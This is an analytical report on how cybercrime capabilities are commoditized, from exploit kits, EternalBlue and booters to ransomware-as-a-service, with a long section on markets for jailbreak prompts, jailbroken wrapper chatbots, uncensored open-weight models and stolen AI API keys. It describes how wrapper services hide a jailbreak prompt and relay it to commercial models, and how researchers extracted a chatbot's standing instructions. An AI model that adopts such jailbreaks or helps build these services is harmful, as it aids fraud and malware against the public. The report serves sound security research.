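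Researchers may then publish code that demonstrates the flaw, called a proof of concept, often so that defenders can test their own systems. Finally, someone turns this code into a reliable attack and puts it in an exploit kit or a free tool.

Allodi's data fit this route reasonably well. Some exploits first sold on their own later reappeared in kits and malware packages, which suggests kit authors picked the ones that had proved reliable. Three quarters of the repackaged exploits returned to the market within 184 days of first appearing.

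Publishing an exploit can wipe out its price almost immediately. One RuMarket seller asked $3,000 for a Windows exploit, but an administrator blocked the sale because the code was about to become public. Attackers with no money gain the most from publication, provided the free version works.

Exploits can also skip stages on the way to common use. Poireault (2026), in *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*, reports on a researcher who published more than 30 proof-of-concept exploits without first disclosing the flaws. In such cases, attackers get the demonstration before a fix is available. Meanwhile, Trend Micro reported in March 2026 that criminals were again seeking exploits for old flaws.

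### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The best-known example of a rare exploit becoming common is EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed to attack a flaw in how Windows computers share files over a network. It let an attacker run code on another computer without the user clicking anything. According to The Washington Post, the NSA used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

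In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools and tried to auction others. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a fix for supported versions of Windows on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the group published EternalBlue, along with DoublePulsar, a program that gave attackers continued access to a computer. EternalBlue was a finished tool, so attackers didn't have to study Microsoft's fix to work out how to exploit the flaw. Within weeks, researchers scanning the internet had found DoublePulsar on tens of thousands of computers.

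WannaCry appeared on 12 May, 28 days after the leak and 59 days after the fix. The ransomware used EternalBlue to copy itself from one computer to the next, and demanded $300 in bitcoin, rising to $600 for victims who delayed. Europol soon counted more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. In England, it disrupted at least 81 of the National Health Service's 236 trusts, which run hospitals and other services. The National Audit Office reported an estimate of 19,000 cancelled appointments.

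That same day the British researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered it. WannaCry shut itself down whenever it got an answer from that address, so the registration stopped most of the spread. Microsoft also released an emergency fix for Windows XP and other versions it no longer supported.

The American and British governments blamed WannaCry on North Korea, whose hackers had years of experience. The attack shows how quickly a second group could reuse an exploit that it probably couldn't have bought. Later in May, developers added a version of EternalBlue to Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing security, which made it available to anyone who could follow a tutorial. On 27 June, another destructive program, NotPetya, spread partly through EternalBlue.

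While the NSA kept EternalBlue secret, ordinary criminals didn't have it, but nobody could fix the flaw it exploited. Disclosure let careful owners protect themselves, but it also gave unskilled attackers a product to use on everyone else. Critics argue that the NSA should have reported the flaw years earlier, which would have given owners much longer to install the fix before a finished exploit leaked. Defenders of secrecy can reply that an early fix would also have shown other experts where to look, though that argument is weaker for an agency that can't keep its tools from being stolen.

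### From disclosure to attack

Attackers have become much faster at exploiting flaws since 2017. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, calculated that the average time from the release of a fix to the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. The security data company VulnCheck found that about 29% of the flaws it added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 were attacked on or before the day they were published.

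Both figures cover only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. They also record the first attacker, who is often highly skilled. Novices usually have to wait for someone to package the exploit, and Allodi's median of 294 days for kits suggests how long that once took.

AI is shortening the work of turning a published fix into an exploit. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) tested whether publicly available models could turn published fixes for Linux into attacks on Android phones, which use a version of Linux at their core. Their automated system selected fixes likely to matter for Android and had an AI agent attempt an exploit. From 152 candidate flaws, it produced 17 working exploits that gave an ordinary app full control of the device. The successful cases took a median of 14.3 hours and cost a median of $321 in model fees. On real Pixel phones, 12 of 14 trials succeeded.

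BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, which would cost about $12,700 at the salary and overheads that Ablon and Bogart assumed. The comparison with the $321 is rough, because the targets were different and the lower figure leaves out failed attempts. Even so, the saving is large enough to justify building exploits for flaws that human specialists would have ignored.

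The best browser exploits may be getting easier to build too. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes how the security company XBOW took six days to combine three Chrome flaws, all since fixed by Google, into a working attack on Windows. BI.ZONE found that the share of real attacks that exploit vulnerabilities rose again in 2026 after falling the year before, and CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026) gives attackers' use of AI as a possible reason.

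Fixes still reach phone owners no faster than before. In the eight cases that Shehada and Qian could trace fully, a fix took a median of 181 days to get from Linux to a Pixel phone. Only three of the 17 exploited flaws appeared in Android's security bulletins, so phone makers may not have known which fixes were urgent. An attacker with one of these exploits would still have to get a malicious app onto the victim's phone.

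## Which parts of cybercrime can be bought ready-made

Even buyers of exploit kits had several jobs left to do or pay for. Novices who lack a skill can buy the result only if somebody sells it to strangers, and for some parts of a crime hardly anybody does.

### What strangers can sell to each other

*Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) studied cybercrime using Oliver Williamson's transaction cost economics, an influential explanation of why firms make some things themselves and buy others. A lot depends on whether a product suits many customers or only one. If every seller's version is much the same, an unhappy buyer can go elsewhere and the seller can find another buyer, so neither needs to trust the other much. When a product is built for a single customer, neither can easily replace the other, so criminals who need one tend to make it themselves or get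 it from someone they know.

A capability is easier to sell if the buyer can specify it in a few words before paying. A buyer can simply order "a thousand American card numbers", but "malware that gets past this company's defences" would take a long discussion with the seller. A capability is also easier to sell if it works on most victims without changes. Web injects, which alter a bank's pages in the victim's browser, usually have to match a particular bank, and van Wegberg and colleagues found none in the markets they studied.

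Buyers also need a way to check what they have bought. Someone who rents an attack on a website can see within minutes whether the site has gone down, but a buyer of supposedly undetectable malware may not learn that it can be detected until a victim's antivirus software catches it.

Unskilled buyers also need support, which is awkward on an anonymous market because buyer and seller have to stay in contact after the sale. Van Wegberg and colleagues suggest that some services are missing from these markets because they can't function after a one-off purchase. Renting is one way to solve this. The seller of Blackhole, for example, included updates and support in the rent.

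### Services for criminals and schemes that make money

A criminal who could buy every tool would still need a scheme that earns money. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, a 2015 literature survey by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, divides the underground economy into profit centres and support centres. Profit centres, such as bank fraud or fake antivirus software, bring in money from victims. Support centres, such as exploit kits and networks of hacked computers, sell services only to other criminals, so their income ultimately has to come from victims too.

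The survey's main example is a spammer who sells imitation designer handbags on Twitter. The spammer buys fake accounts from a group that specialises in registering them. That group pays for internet addresses that Twitter hasn't blocked, phone numbers to verify the accounts, and people to solve the puzzles meant to keep out automated programs. Other suppliers provide the web address and hosting. When someone clicks on the link, an affiliate programme takes the order, charges the card and arranges delivery. The spammer does little except attract the customer, and gets a commission on the sale.

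A beginner in an affiliate programme only has to attract customers, because the programme handles everything else. But attracting customers is hard, and a programme that pays only commission loses very little by accepting people who can't do it. Thomas and colleagues say that a typical programme has hundreds or thousands of affiliates, most of whom may be completely ineffective. Easy entry therefore doesn't show that unskilled people make money. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues still considered it an open question whether criminals had widely adopted ready-made services.

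### Eight markets over six years

Van Wegberg and colleagues studied which parts of cybercrime can be bought ready-made, using data from eight anonymous online markets, from the original Silk Road in 2011 to AlphaBay in 2017. These markets mainly sold drugs, but they hid the identities of buyers and sellers and offered escrow and customer reviews, so they should have been a natural place to sell standard products to strangers.

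The researchers excluded drugs and other physical goods as best they could, which left about 44,000 listings and 564,000 transactions. They sorted 1,500 listings by hand and used them to train a program that sorted the rest. They estimated revenue by counting each customer review as one sale at the price listed at the time, which gives a minimum because many buyers leave no review. The program was right only about three quarters of the time, so the smaller figures are rough.

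About a third of the listings offered something that a criminal business could use:

| Component | Listings | Revenue, 2011–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-out, mostly payment card details | 12,125 | $7,864,318 |
| Websites, proxies and hacked servers | 664 | $286,405 |
| Email lists and spam services | 550 | $97,280 |
| Phone numbers and accounts | 261 | $74,587 |
| Malware | 310 | $57,598 |
| Botnets (networks of hijacked computers) | 125 | $46,904 |
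| Exploits | 115 | $17,603 |
| Remote access tools | 105 | $16,070 |
| Malicious phone apps | 144 | $12,815 |
| Hosting | 20 | $1,182 |

Cash-out, which means turning stolen data into money, brought in 93% of the total. That figure makes the trade look more substantial than it was, because the category includes tutorials, and its best-selling group consisted of computer-generated card numbers that no bank had issued. All the exploits together earned less in six years than six standalone packages would have cost at RuMarket's median price. The exploits were mostly basic products, such as malicious Office macros, with a median price of about $5.

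Consumers were nearly as important as criminal businesses, spending about $7 million on products such as fake passports, pirated software and hacked Netflix accounts. Guides and tutorials alone earned $2.6 million, more than four times as much as all the business components except cash-out combined. Another $5.8 million came from custom listings, which are nearly the opposite of a commodity because each is for one particular buyer.

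Van Wegberg and colleagues concluded that commoditization was "spottier" than people had assumed. Sales grew, but not as rapidly as industry reports had led people to expect. The researchers found no one selling customer support for victims, which a ransomware gang needs because many victims have never paid in cryptocurrency. The FBI put ransomware's takings in 2016 at over $1 billion, and malware, infections and cash-out services all seemed to be for sale. If buying these parts were enough, they argue, newcomers should have rushed in and sales of the parts should have soared. Sales had not soared, so the researchers infer that some critical steps were still hard to outsource.

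Another possible explanation is that the newcomers were buying elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that anonymous markets are a poor fit for subscriptions, affiliate programmes and sellers who don't use English. Most of the successful products in this trade, including rented exploit kits, fit that description. The study is good evidence that few people bought the parts of a cybercrime one at a time from English-language markets, but much weaker evidence about rentals.

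### The tax that cheats impose

Revenue also doesn't show that the goods worked. A botnet listing titled only "source" caused a spike in sales in 2014, although its ten reviews were rather negative.

In 2009, Herley and Florêncio argued in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* that cheating should make such markets nearly worthless. They were writing about public chat channels where anyone with a username could offer stolen card numbers. People there called the cheats "rippers". Their argument starts from George Akerlof's analysis of used cars, some of which are "lemons" with hidden defects.

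Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The owner of a car of quality q will accept any price above q, and a buyer who could see the quality would pay up to 1.5q, so every car could find a buyer. But if only the owners can see the quality, at any price p up to 1, only cars of quality below p are offered for sale. Their average quality is p/2, so buyers will pay at most 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p. That is less than the asking price, so no cars are sold.

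Criminal goods are even riskier to buy than used cars. A stolen card number is valuable only if nobody else is using it, but the seller can sell it ten times. On one channel, 22% of the card numbers that people posted failed a simple arithmetic check that every real number passes. The channel's commands for checking whether a card was valid didn't work as advertised, and its administrator may have used them to steal the numbers. Some kits for setting up fake bank websites secretly sent a copy of the stolen passwords to the kit's author.

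Herley and Florêncio describe the risk of meeting a ripper as a tax on every transaction. If a card number costs p, a genuine one yields v, and buyers insist on doubling their money, the share of rippers the market can bear is:

r = 1 − 2p ÷ v

They take a price of $3.50 and assume that a genuine number yields $35 after banks have stopped 90% of the fraud. The share of rippers is then 80%. For every 1,000 numbers sold, rippers would collect $2,800 and sellers of genuine numbers $700.

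This is an illustration, since none of the studies Herley and Florêncio drew on had observed a completed sale. It is also sensitive to the assumptions. If banks stopped 95% of the fraud, the share would fall to 60%. The argument about who pays the tax holds up better. Criminals who find a reliable partner will keep dealing with that partner and stop using the open market, which leaves it to newcomers, people selling goods they can't profit from themselves, and rippers. Herley and Florêncio compare this market to the Klondike gold rush, in which most prospectors found nothing while Seattle's merchants sold them more than $25 million of supplies. The healthy trade in guides to making money fits that comparison well.

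### Forums with their own courts

One reply is that criminals learned to run better markets. Allodi and colleagues compared Carders.de, the failed German forum, with a working Russian forum they call HackMarket.ru, which appears to be the same forum as RuMarket. Both had rules and reputation scores, but these worked only on the Russian forum.

Buyers on the forum Carders.de were in effect choosing sellers at random. Banned members had higher reputation scores than members in good standing. Newcomers were supposed to write five posts before they could trade, but more than half of the traders started sooner. Most private conversations were about trades, and known rippers (traders who cheat their partners) received as many unsolicited private messages as everyone else.

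HackMarket.ru checked applicants' history on other criminal forums before admitting them. Only members with more than 30 posts could change someone's reputation, and the forum limited how many points they could give each day. A buyer who felt cheated could bring a case in a section of the forum for disputes, with chat logs and payment records as evidence, and other members could join in as witnesses. One seller ignored a complaint over $390 and lost automatically after seven days. Another fought a $2,800 case for 29 days and lost. A third won a $1,400 case by showing that they had never collected the payment. The forum banned the two sellers who lost, and they couldn't easily return.

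Three cases are too few to show that the verdicts were usually fair, and the researchers couldn't count private trades on a forum that was still active. But sellers who defend themselves must value their reputation. Allodi later found other signs that buyers were careful. In a small sample of advertisements, five of the nine that gave catalogue numbers for the flaws they exploited showed evidence of a sale, compared with one of the five that gave no description. The only four standalone packages that attracted no replies cost $100 to $300, so buyers may have thought they were too cheap to be real.

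This evidence shows that criminals can run a working market. But the forum was little use to novices, because it kept rippers out by making entry difficult for everyone, and someone with no record on other forums would have failed the background check. People who couldn't get in had to use more open markets, where cheats are common, as later buyers of criminal chatbots also found.

### Booters

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or an internet connection with traffic from many machines until real users can't get through. Booters, also known as stressers, are websites that carry out these attacks for paying customers. Their operators often claim to be helping people test their own servers.

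*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes DDoS-for-hire services that almost anyone can use. Subscriptions start at a few dollars, and about $20 buys a month of unlimited attacks. Some services accept commands in a chat channel. Typical users include teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam and gamers who want to knock an opponent offline. Many wrongly believe that using them is legal.

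Booters meet every condition for selling to strangers. The customer only has to identify a target, much the same attack works on most targets, and the result is visible almost immediately. The customer doesn't need a way to make money from the attack, because the goal is usually just disruption. Van Wegberg and colleagues noted that booters mostly serve consumers who attack other consumers.

Running a booter may not take much skill either. Vu and colleagues report that many operators started as customers, and that some smaller booters pass their orders to a larger one. Most booters earn very little, although a few have made hundreds of thousands of dollars.

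Prices for DDoS-for-hire services have stayed low. Six services that police shut down in May 2025 charged as little as €10, according to ASIS International, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that one of them had plans from $20 to $379 a month. Greig's *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (2026) reports that a service seized by US authorities in September 2026 had more than 550,000 users and charged from €25 to €19,999, so some of its customers presumably had large budgets. Hackread's *Operation PowerOFF* reports that a police operation in April 2026 found details of more than three million user accounts. Many of these may belong to the same people or to people who never paid, but the market is clearly large. Europol said that users with little technical knowledge could follow step-by-step tutorials.

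The attacks customers buy from booters usually last five to ten minutes. They can overwhelm a home connection or an unprotected server, but Vu and colleagues say they are often too weak to take down a major site. Many sites also pay companies such as Cloudflare to filter out the traffic. The attacks may be getting stronger, since some booters now use botnets as well as their own servers. Woollacott (2026) reports in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* that DDoS attacks in general have become fewer but more intense.

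### Ransomware-as-a-service

Ransomware groups also rent out their product, but it is much harder to use. In ransomware-as-a-service, a core group writes the malware, runs the payment site and often negotiates with victims. Affiliates break into organisations, install the ransomware and share the ransom with the group. The group therefore provides the customer support that van Wegberg and colleagues couldn't find for sale.

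The work left to affiliates varies the most from one victim to the next. Exploit kits such as Angler could deliver ransomware automatically, but the ransoms were small. Groups that attack whole companies can demand far more, but someone has to find a way into each network, work out which systems matter and reach the backups before anyone notices. Nobody can specify that work in advance. Affiliates usually keep most of the ransom, which suggests that people who can do this work are scarcer than ransomware, although affiliates may also demand a larger share because they take more of the risk.

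This division of labour lets a core group grow quickly. ScanNetSecurity's *中核メンバーわずか 9 人、AI とアフィリエイト活用で数カ月でトップクラスのランサムウェア犯罪組織に* (2026) describes a group with only nine core members that used AI and affiliates to become one of the largest ransomware groups within months. More than one new group also appears each week, according to Palmer's *A New Ransomware Threat Actor Emerges Every Week, Warns Report* (2026).

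Analysts disagree about whether a few groups dominate ransomware. *Qilin Dominates Ransomware Market* (Maundrill, 2026) described a market consolidating around big names in July 2026. But *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports figures from the security company Check Point showing that the ten largest groups accounted for a record low of less than half of activity from July to September, while the number of victims reached a record high. Both could be true, since they cover different periods and one group can grow while the rest of the top ten shrinks. *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) counts almost 3,000 attacks in the same three months and names Qilin and The Gentlemen as the leaders.

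Counts of groups and victims don't measure attackers' skill, so these numbers don't show an influx of novices. Affiliates can move from one programme to another, and a new name may belong to experienced criminals who have left an old group.

Affiliates can avoid some of the work by buying access to a network that someone else has already broken into. This would be the most useful purchase for a beginner, although they would still have to find their way around the network. Such access is becoming harder to find. *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that sellers moved to private channels during 2026, which gives defenders fewer warnings. The move probably also shuts out buyers who don't already know a seller.

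## What sellers of jailbreaks and jailbroken chatbots offer

Since 2023, criminals have advertised dozens of chatbots that never refuse a request, along with the jailbreaks they rely on and stolen access to ordinary AI accounts. Such a chatbot looks like an ideal product to sell to strangers because every customer can use the same one, and the seller doesn't need to know what any of them is planning.

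Nearly all of these products depend on models that legitimate companies trained, because training a competitive model from scratch takes a lot of money, data and computing power. The products differ mainly in how the buyer reaches the model and how much of the work the seller does.

Most of the evidence from after 2023 comes from companies that sell security products, including TrendAI, Rapid7, Cato Networks, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco, Sophos, Group-IB, BI.ZONE and Check Point. These companies have a commercial reason to make the trade sound dangerous, so their findings are most convincing when they suggest it is less dangerous, such as when a company finds that a supposedly advanced criminal AI is an ordinary model under another name.

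### Prompts sold as text

The simplest product is the jailbreak itself, a passage of text that the buyer pastes into an ordinary chatbot. The buyer uses their own account and the AI company runs the model, so the seller needs no server and only has to write a new prompt when the old one stops working.

Prompts are hard to keep selling because they are easy to copy. Buyers could also leak the source code of early exploit kits, but leaking a prompt takes only a forum post. Many prompts were never for sale. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study of malicious services that run on language models, collected 182 jailbreak prompts from 2023. Three came from commercial services, and the other 179 came from chatbots that members of the public had published on two legitimate websites, Poe and FlowGPT.

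Sites such as FlowGPT let users combine an existing model with their own prompt and publish the result. Lin and colleagues searched these sites, tested the suspicious chatbots and found 198 that could produce readable phishing emails, working scam pages or malicious code that compiled. On FlowGPT, these chatbots averaged 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for 100 popular chatbots of other kinds. The comparison is rough, because the researchers picked the 100 by hand and a few very popular chatbots can raise an average, but many people were evidently trying jailbroken chatbots without paying a criminal. Visitors could also copy the prompts behind 143 of the 198, which were visible.

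Criminals still trade prompts, and Group-IB (2026) reports that sales grew between 2024 and 2025. Most of the 251 posts it counted on the subject concerned OpenAI's models. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026) found that more than 77% of some 7,400 underground posts about AI were about bypassing restrictions on public models. Discussion rose sharply in December 2025 and January 2026, which BI.ZONE attributes to a series of new models from the major companies. A new model can make old prompts useless, so some posters may have been looking for replacements.

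### Wrapper services

A wrapper service lets the buyer use a jailbroken chatbot, through a website account or a bot in the messaging app Telegram, without seeing the jailbreak prompt. The seller adds the prompt to each of the buyer's messages and sends both to an AI company's model through an API, the interface that lets one program send requests to another. Customers have a harder time reselling a prompt they can't see, just as exploit kit sellers protected their code by renting out a server.

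Someone who sells access to a jailbroken chatbot has more to maintain than someone who sells jailbreak prompts. They have to keep the jailbreak working, replace blocked accounts, collect payments and, unless the access is stolen, pay the AI company for each message. The charge per message probably explains why some services limit how many messages customers can send. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) describes Kriminal.ai, which has a limited free version and four paid ones, from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800. A customer who used the full allowance would pay 5 to 6.5 cents a message.

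Kriminal.ai denies in its advertising that its service is a jailbreak on top of someone else's model. But researchers at the security company ThreatDown found the name of Grok, xAI's model, in the site's code, and when they asked the chatbot what it was, it answered Grok 4. A chatbot's answer about its identity is weak evidence, since a seller can tell it what to say, but this one matched the code and contradicted the advertising. The code also listed Anthropic's Claude, but the researchers found no other evidence that the service used it.

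The site claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Even if those numbers are true, the average is about eight messages per user, which seems more like curiosity than regular work.

### Open-weight models with the refusals removed

Anyone can download an open-weight model with its refusals already removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified more than 11,000 of these "uncensored" models, some with over a million downloads and one with over 19 million. It also found them in hundreds of malicious applications, for purposes ranging from malicious code to child sexual abuse material. Most of the downloads may have nothing to do with cybercrime, because people also want uncensored models for fiction and erotic role-play.

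The model files are free, so sellers charge for convenience. Cisco Talos points out that larger models, which generally give better answers, need more powerful hardware. A seller can provide that hardware and a chat window for using the model. The seller has to keep the servers running, but no AI company can withdraw a model already on them.

*Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a service that a seller advertised in August 2026 as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The seller claimed that it ran on a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos couldn't verify this and suspects, with low confidence, that the model is a version of Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The monthly price was $35 to $75 on the forum but about $22 to $47 on the service's own website, and Sophos couldn't explain the difference.

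Other sellers have done much the same. SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models* describes Nytheon AI, which offered several legitimate open-source models through one website. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that Positive Technologies and ITMO University studied the leaked source code of another service, which used an open model from the French company Mistral and instructed it to pose as an unrestricted AI. More than 4,000 people had registered for the service, but only about 200 had paid.

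Open-weight models are usually less capable than closed ones. The same researchers estimate that they take 5 to 13 months to catch up on hacking tasks. That delay probably matters little to a buyer who wants phishing emails, but more to one who wants help with a difficult intrusion. Check Point Research (2026) found that forum users at all skill levels were exploring open models they could run themselves, mainly to avoid moderation and bans.

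### Stolen accounts and API keys

Criminals also sell access to AI services that someone else is paying for. The buyer gets a customer's account login or API key, a secret code the AI company uses to identify which account to charge. The buyer is using the company's own model with its safeguards still in place, so they may need a jailbreak as well. The seller doesn't have to maintain any software but needs a steady supply of new credentials, because owners will cancel the stolen ones once they notice the theft.

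Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a survey of the underground market, explains why stolen access to AI accounts sells. Buyers can avoid restrictions tied to their own identities and use more capable models at the victim's expense. A company's account may also contain source code, legal drafts or customer data, which could be worth more to a thief than the AI. Rapid7 thinks criminals at the cheap end of the market often default to free tools or stolen access, while subscriptions are more common in the middle.

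Wrapper services also need API keys, and in February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described a thriving black market in them. It said attackers often steal the keys from badly secured open-source AI software. Paubox reports that MessiahGPT, a service that appeared on a criminal forum in August 2026, starts at $8 a month and offers 50 free queries without registration. Stolen keys could help explain prices this low, though a small open-weight model would also be cheap to run.

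### The market in 2023

Lin and colleagues give the most detailed picture of the early market for commercial services. They gathered 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, using 145 search terms related to language models. Only 25 of the listings were for malicious AI services. Those 25 advertised 14 different services, and one seller had posted 11 of them. The number of these malicious listings rose from two to 12 during July and August 2023.

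The study gives a price range of $5 to $199 a month, but this includes flat fees as well as monthly ones. Evil-GPT charged a flat fee of $10 and WolfGPT one of $150, while BLACKHATGPT cost $199 a month. DarkGPT, which falls outside the range, sold 50 messages for 78 cents. Services that relied on jailbreak prompts were often cheaper than those with specially trained models. Two of them, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, cost 10 tokens of the internal currency of Hack Forums, a large hacking forum.

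Lin and colleagues call these services a cheap source of malicious code, comparing them with a worm that cost $399 on an underground forum. The comparison slightly overstates the savings, because two months of BLACKHATGPT cost almost as much and its customers still had to turn the chatbot's answers into a working attack.

Buyers didn't always get the service they paid for. The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, two as free samples and seven through purchase. They paid for three others, WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, but never received access. The seller of DarkBERT grew suspicious when they asked what it could do and refused to deal with them.

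Cisco Talos also failed to get access to FraudGPT. After long negotiations, the seller provided a login that didn't work, then asked for cryptocurrency for a program to bypass the login page. Several other victims described the same fraud. Rapid7 nevertheless calls FraudGPT a staple of the underground economy in 2026, so several sellers may be using the name, including at least one who has no product.

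### One name, many WormGPTs

WormGPT was the most notorious of the 2023 services. Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, reports that it was announced on Hack Forums in March 2023 and publicly released in June. It ran on GPT-J, a fairly small open-weight model from 2021. A subscription cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost about €5,000. According to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, the creator claimed to have trained the model further on malicious material, particularly malware.

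By August the creator, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, was adding restrictions to a product he had advertised as having none. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that customers were trying to use it for ransomware and phishing, and that he now described it as "a more controlled environment". The service shut down on 8 August, the day the article appeared, and its makers blamed the publicity.

Lin and colleagues found two cryptocurrency addresses used for WormGPT payments. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, the addresses received 84 payments totaling $28,325. The average payment, about $337, was nearly three times the monthly price of €109 that the researchers recorded, so some customers probably paid for a year or for a private installation.

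The last payment came five weeks after the announced shutdown. Either the seller quietly kept selling or people were still paying for a service that no longer existed. The researchers themselves paid and received nothing, so the $28,325 is better evidence of what people would pay for WormGPT than of how many were using it.

Other sellers soon took over the name. Two people using different aliases advertised new WormGPTs on the criminal site BreachForums, one in October 2024 and the other in February 2025. Simonovich gained access to both. The 2024 version used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and had a Telegram channel with about 7,500 members. The 2025 version was a wrapper around Grok.

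Another seller began promoting WormGPT 4 in September 2025. Unit 42 gives its prices as $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for lifetime access. Lifetime access cost only $45 more than a year's subscription, which suggests that the seller didn't expect the service to last long.

In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, TrendAI's review of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho think it extremely unlikely that any of the newer WormGPT services descends from the original. They also question a website with a similar name that claims to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors. Buyers can learn almost nothing about quality from the WormGPT name because nobody controls it, whereas the owner of a brand would usually lose money by ruining its reputation.

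### Xanthorox and the private servers

The developer of Xanthorox tried to set it apart from services like these by promising custom-built models on dedicated servers, with no outside AI company involved. If true, this would have given customers privacy and protected the service from bans. The developer announced Xanthorox on Telegram in October 2024, advertised it on darknet forums from February 2025 and published video tutorials on YouTube. Access cost $300 a month, or $2,500 a year for an advanced package.

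Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested that claim in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. They got the chatbot to reveal its standing instructions, which included a jailbreak. This was odd, because someone who builds their own model can leave out the refusals. The chatbot also repeatedly identified its underlying model as Google's Gemini Pro. Google then confirmed that Xanthorox had been using its models in violation of its policies. This is the strongest evidence, because Google can check its own records.

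Google Threat Intelligence Group later found that Xanthorox combined several commercial AI products, including Gemini, with open-source software. Google disabled the accounts it had linked to the service. Rapid7 still included a Xanthorox price list in its June 2026 survey, so at least the advertising seems to have continued.

Dependence on Google also limited what the developer could sell. The terms of service banned illegal uses, and the developer threatened to close the accounts of customers who made phishing sites. The internet search option produced an error message. Sancho and colleagues suggest that the developer avoided features that might have attracted Google's attention. Their article also promotes the company's filtering product, but the argument makes sense without it. Someone who sells a wrapper has to restrict how customers use it to keep it online, even while advertising an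 AI without limits.

Ciancaglini and Sancho found the same dependence across the market in 2025. The dominant business was jailbreak-as-a-service, in which customers pay for continuing access to a jailbroken model. They saw no homegrown models running on criminals' own servers. ReliaQuest, another security company, reviewed criminal forums and similarly found that most people there were trying to get more out of existing models.

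Researchers agree less about how stable the market is. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe fewer new brands than in earlier years and a handful of sellers who have lasted. Rapid7 describes a volatile market with many short-lived rebrands, some of them simple scams. Both accounts could be right if a few established services last while cheap Telegram bots constantly appear and disappear.

### KawaiiGPT and the price of nothing

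Paid services also compete with free ones such as KawaiiGPT, which was first seen in July 2025 and is available on the software-sharing site GitHub. Unit 42 often needed less than five minutes to set it up on a Linux computer. Its creator reported more than 500 registered users, several hundred of them active each week. Its Telegram channel had 180 members in early November 2025.

KawaiiGPT's creator says it is a custom-built model. Unit 42 discusses it as a purpose-built malicious model but doesn't confirm this claim. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe it as a wrapper that uses commercial models such as DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi K2. Their account is more plausible, because a program that is ready in five minutes probably doesn't include a large model. Rapid7 sees little evidence that KawaiiGPT can do much beyond basic AI functions, but worries that free tools make AI-assisted crime look easy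 and safe to beginners.

All these services, free or paid, have few known customers. Discussion of them also seems limited. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of the dark-web forum Dread, counted only 109 mentions of WormGPT, FraudGPT and three similar names. Private channels may hide more activity, but Hughes and colleagues found that criminals who had taken up AI mostly used mainstream products, which would leave specialised sellers with a fairly small share of the demand.

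### How the products compare with exploit kits

Jailbreak sellers have copied much of the exploit kit business, including monthly rents, support and free trials. What they rent out is quite different.

| | Rented exploit kit | Wrapper service | Open-weight model without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is packaged | Several exploits, a server and a control panel | A jailbreak, access to another company's model and a chat window | A modified model, sometimes with hosting and a chat window |
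| Who updates it | Kit author | Seller updates the jailbreak; AI company updates the model | Whoever publishes or hosts the model |
| Who can switch it off | Kit author, hosting company or police | Seller, AI company, hosting company or police | Host or police if rented; nobody else once the buyer has a copy |
| What the buyer still does | Finds visitors, supplies a malicious program, makes money from infections | Asks the right questions, checks the answers, carries out the attack | The same, and runs the model if not renting it |

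An exploit kit carried out part of the attack by itself, whereas a chatbot mostly produces text or code that the buyer has to evaluate and decide how to use.

Wrapper sellers are more exposed than exploit kit sellers were, because they have to send every customer's question to an AI company that forbids their business and can block their account. The Blackhole exploit kit worked without any help from browser makers.

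Some sellers are trying to do more of the buyer's work. Xanthorox's developer also advertises an agent that turns a written request for malware into a finished program, although Sancho and colleagues couldn't test it directly. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim has built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. If products like these work reliably, customers could buy part of an attack instead of advice about one, which would make the trade more like the one in exploit kits.

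## Whether unskilled buyers get anything useful

Some buyers of jailbroken chatbots get nothing, as Lin and colleagues found with WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT. The sellers' websites had promised to email access automatically as soon as the cryptocurrency arrived. Other people also complained of scams, but in forum discussions separate from the sellers' advertising pages, so a newcomer who read only those pages would have seen no warning.

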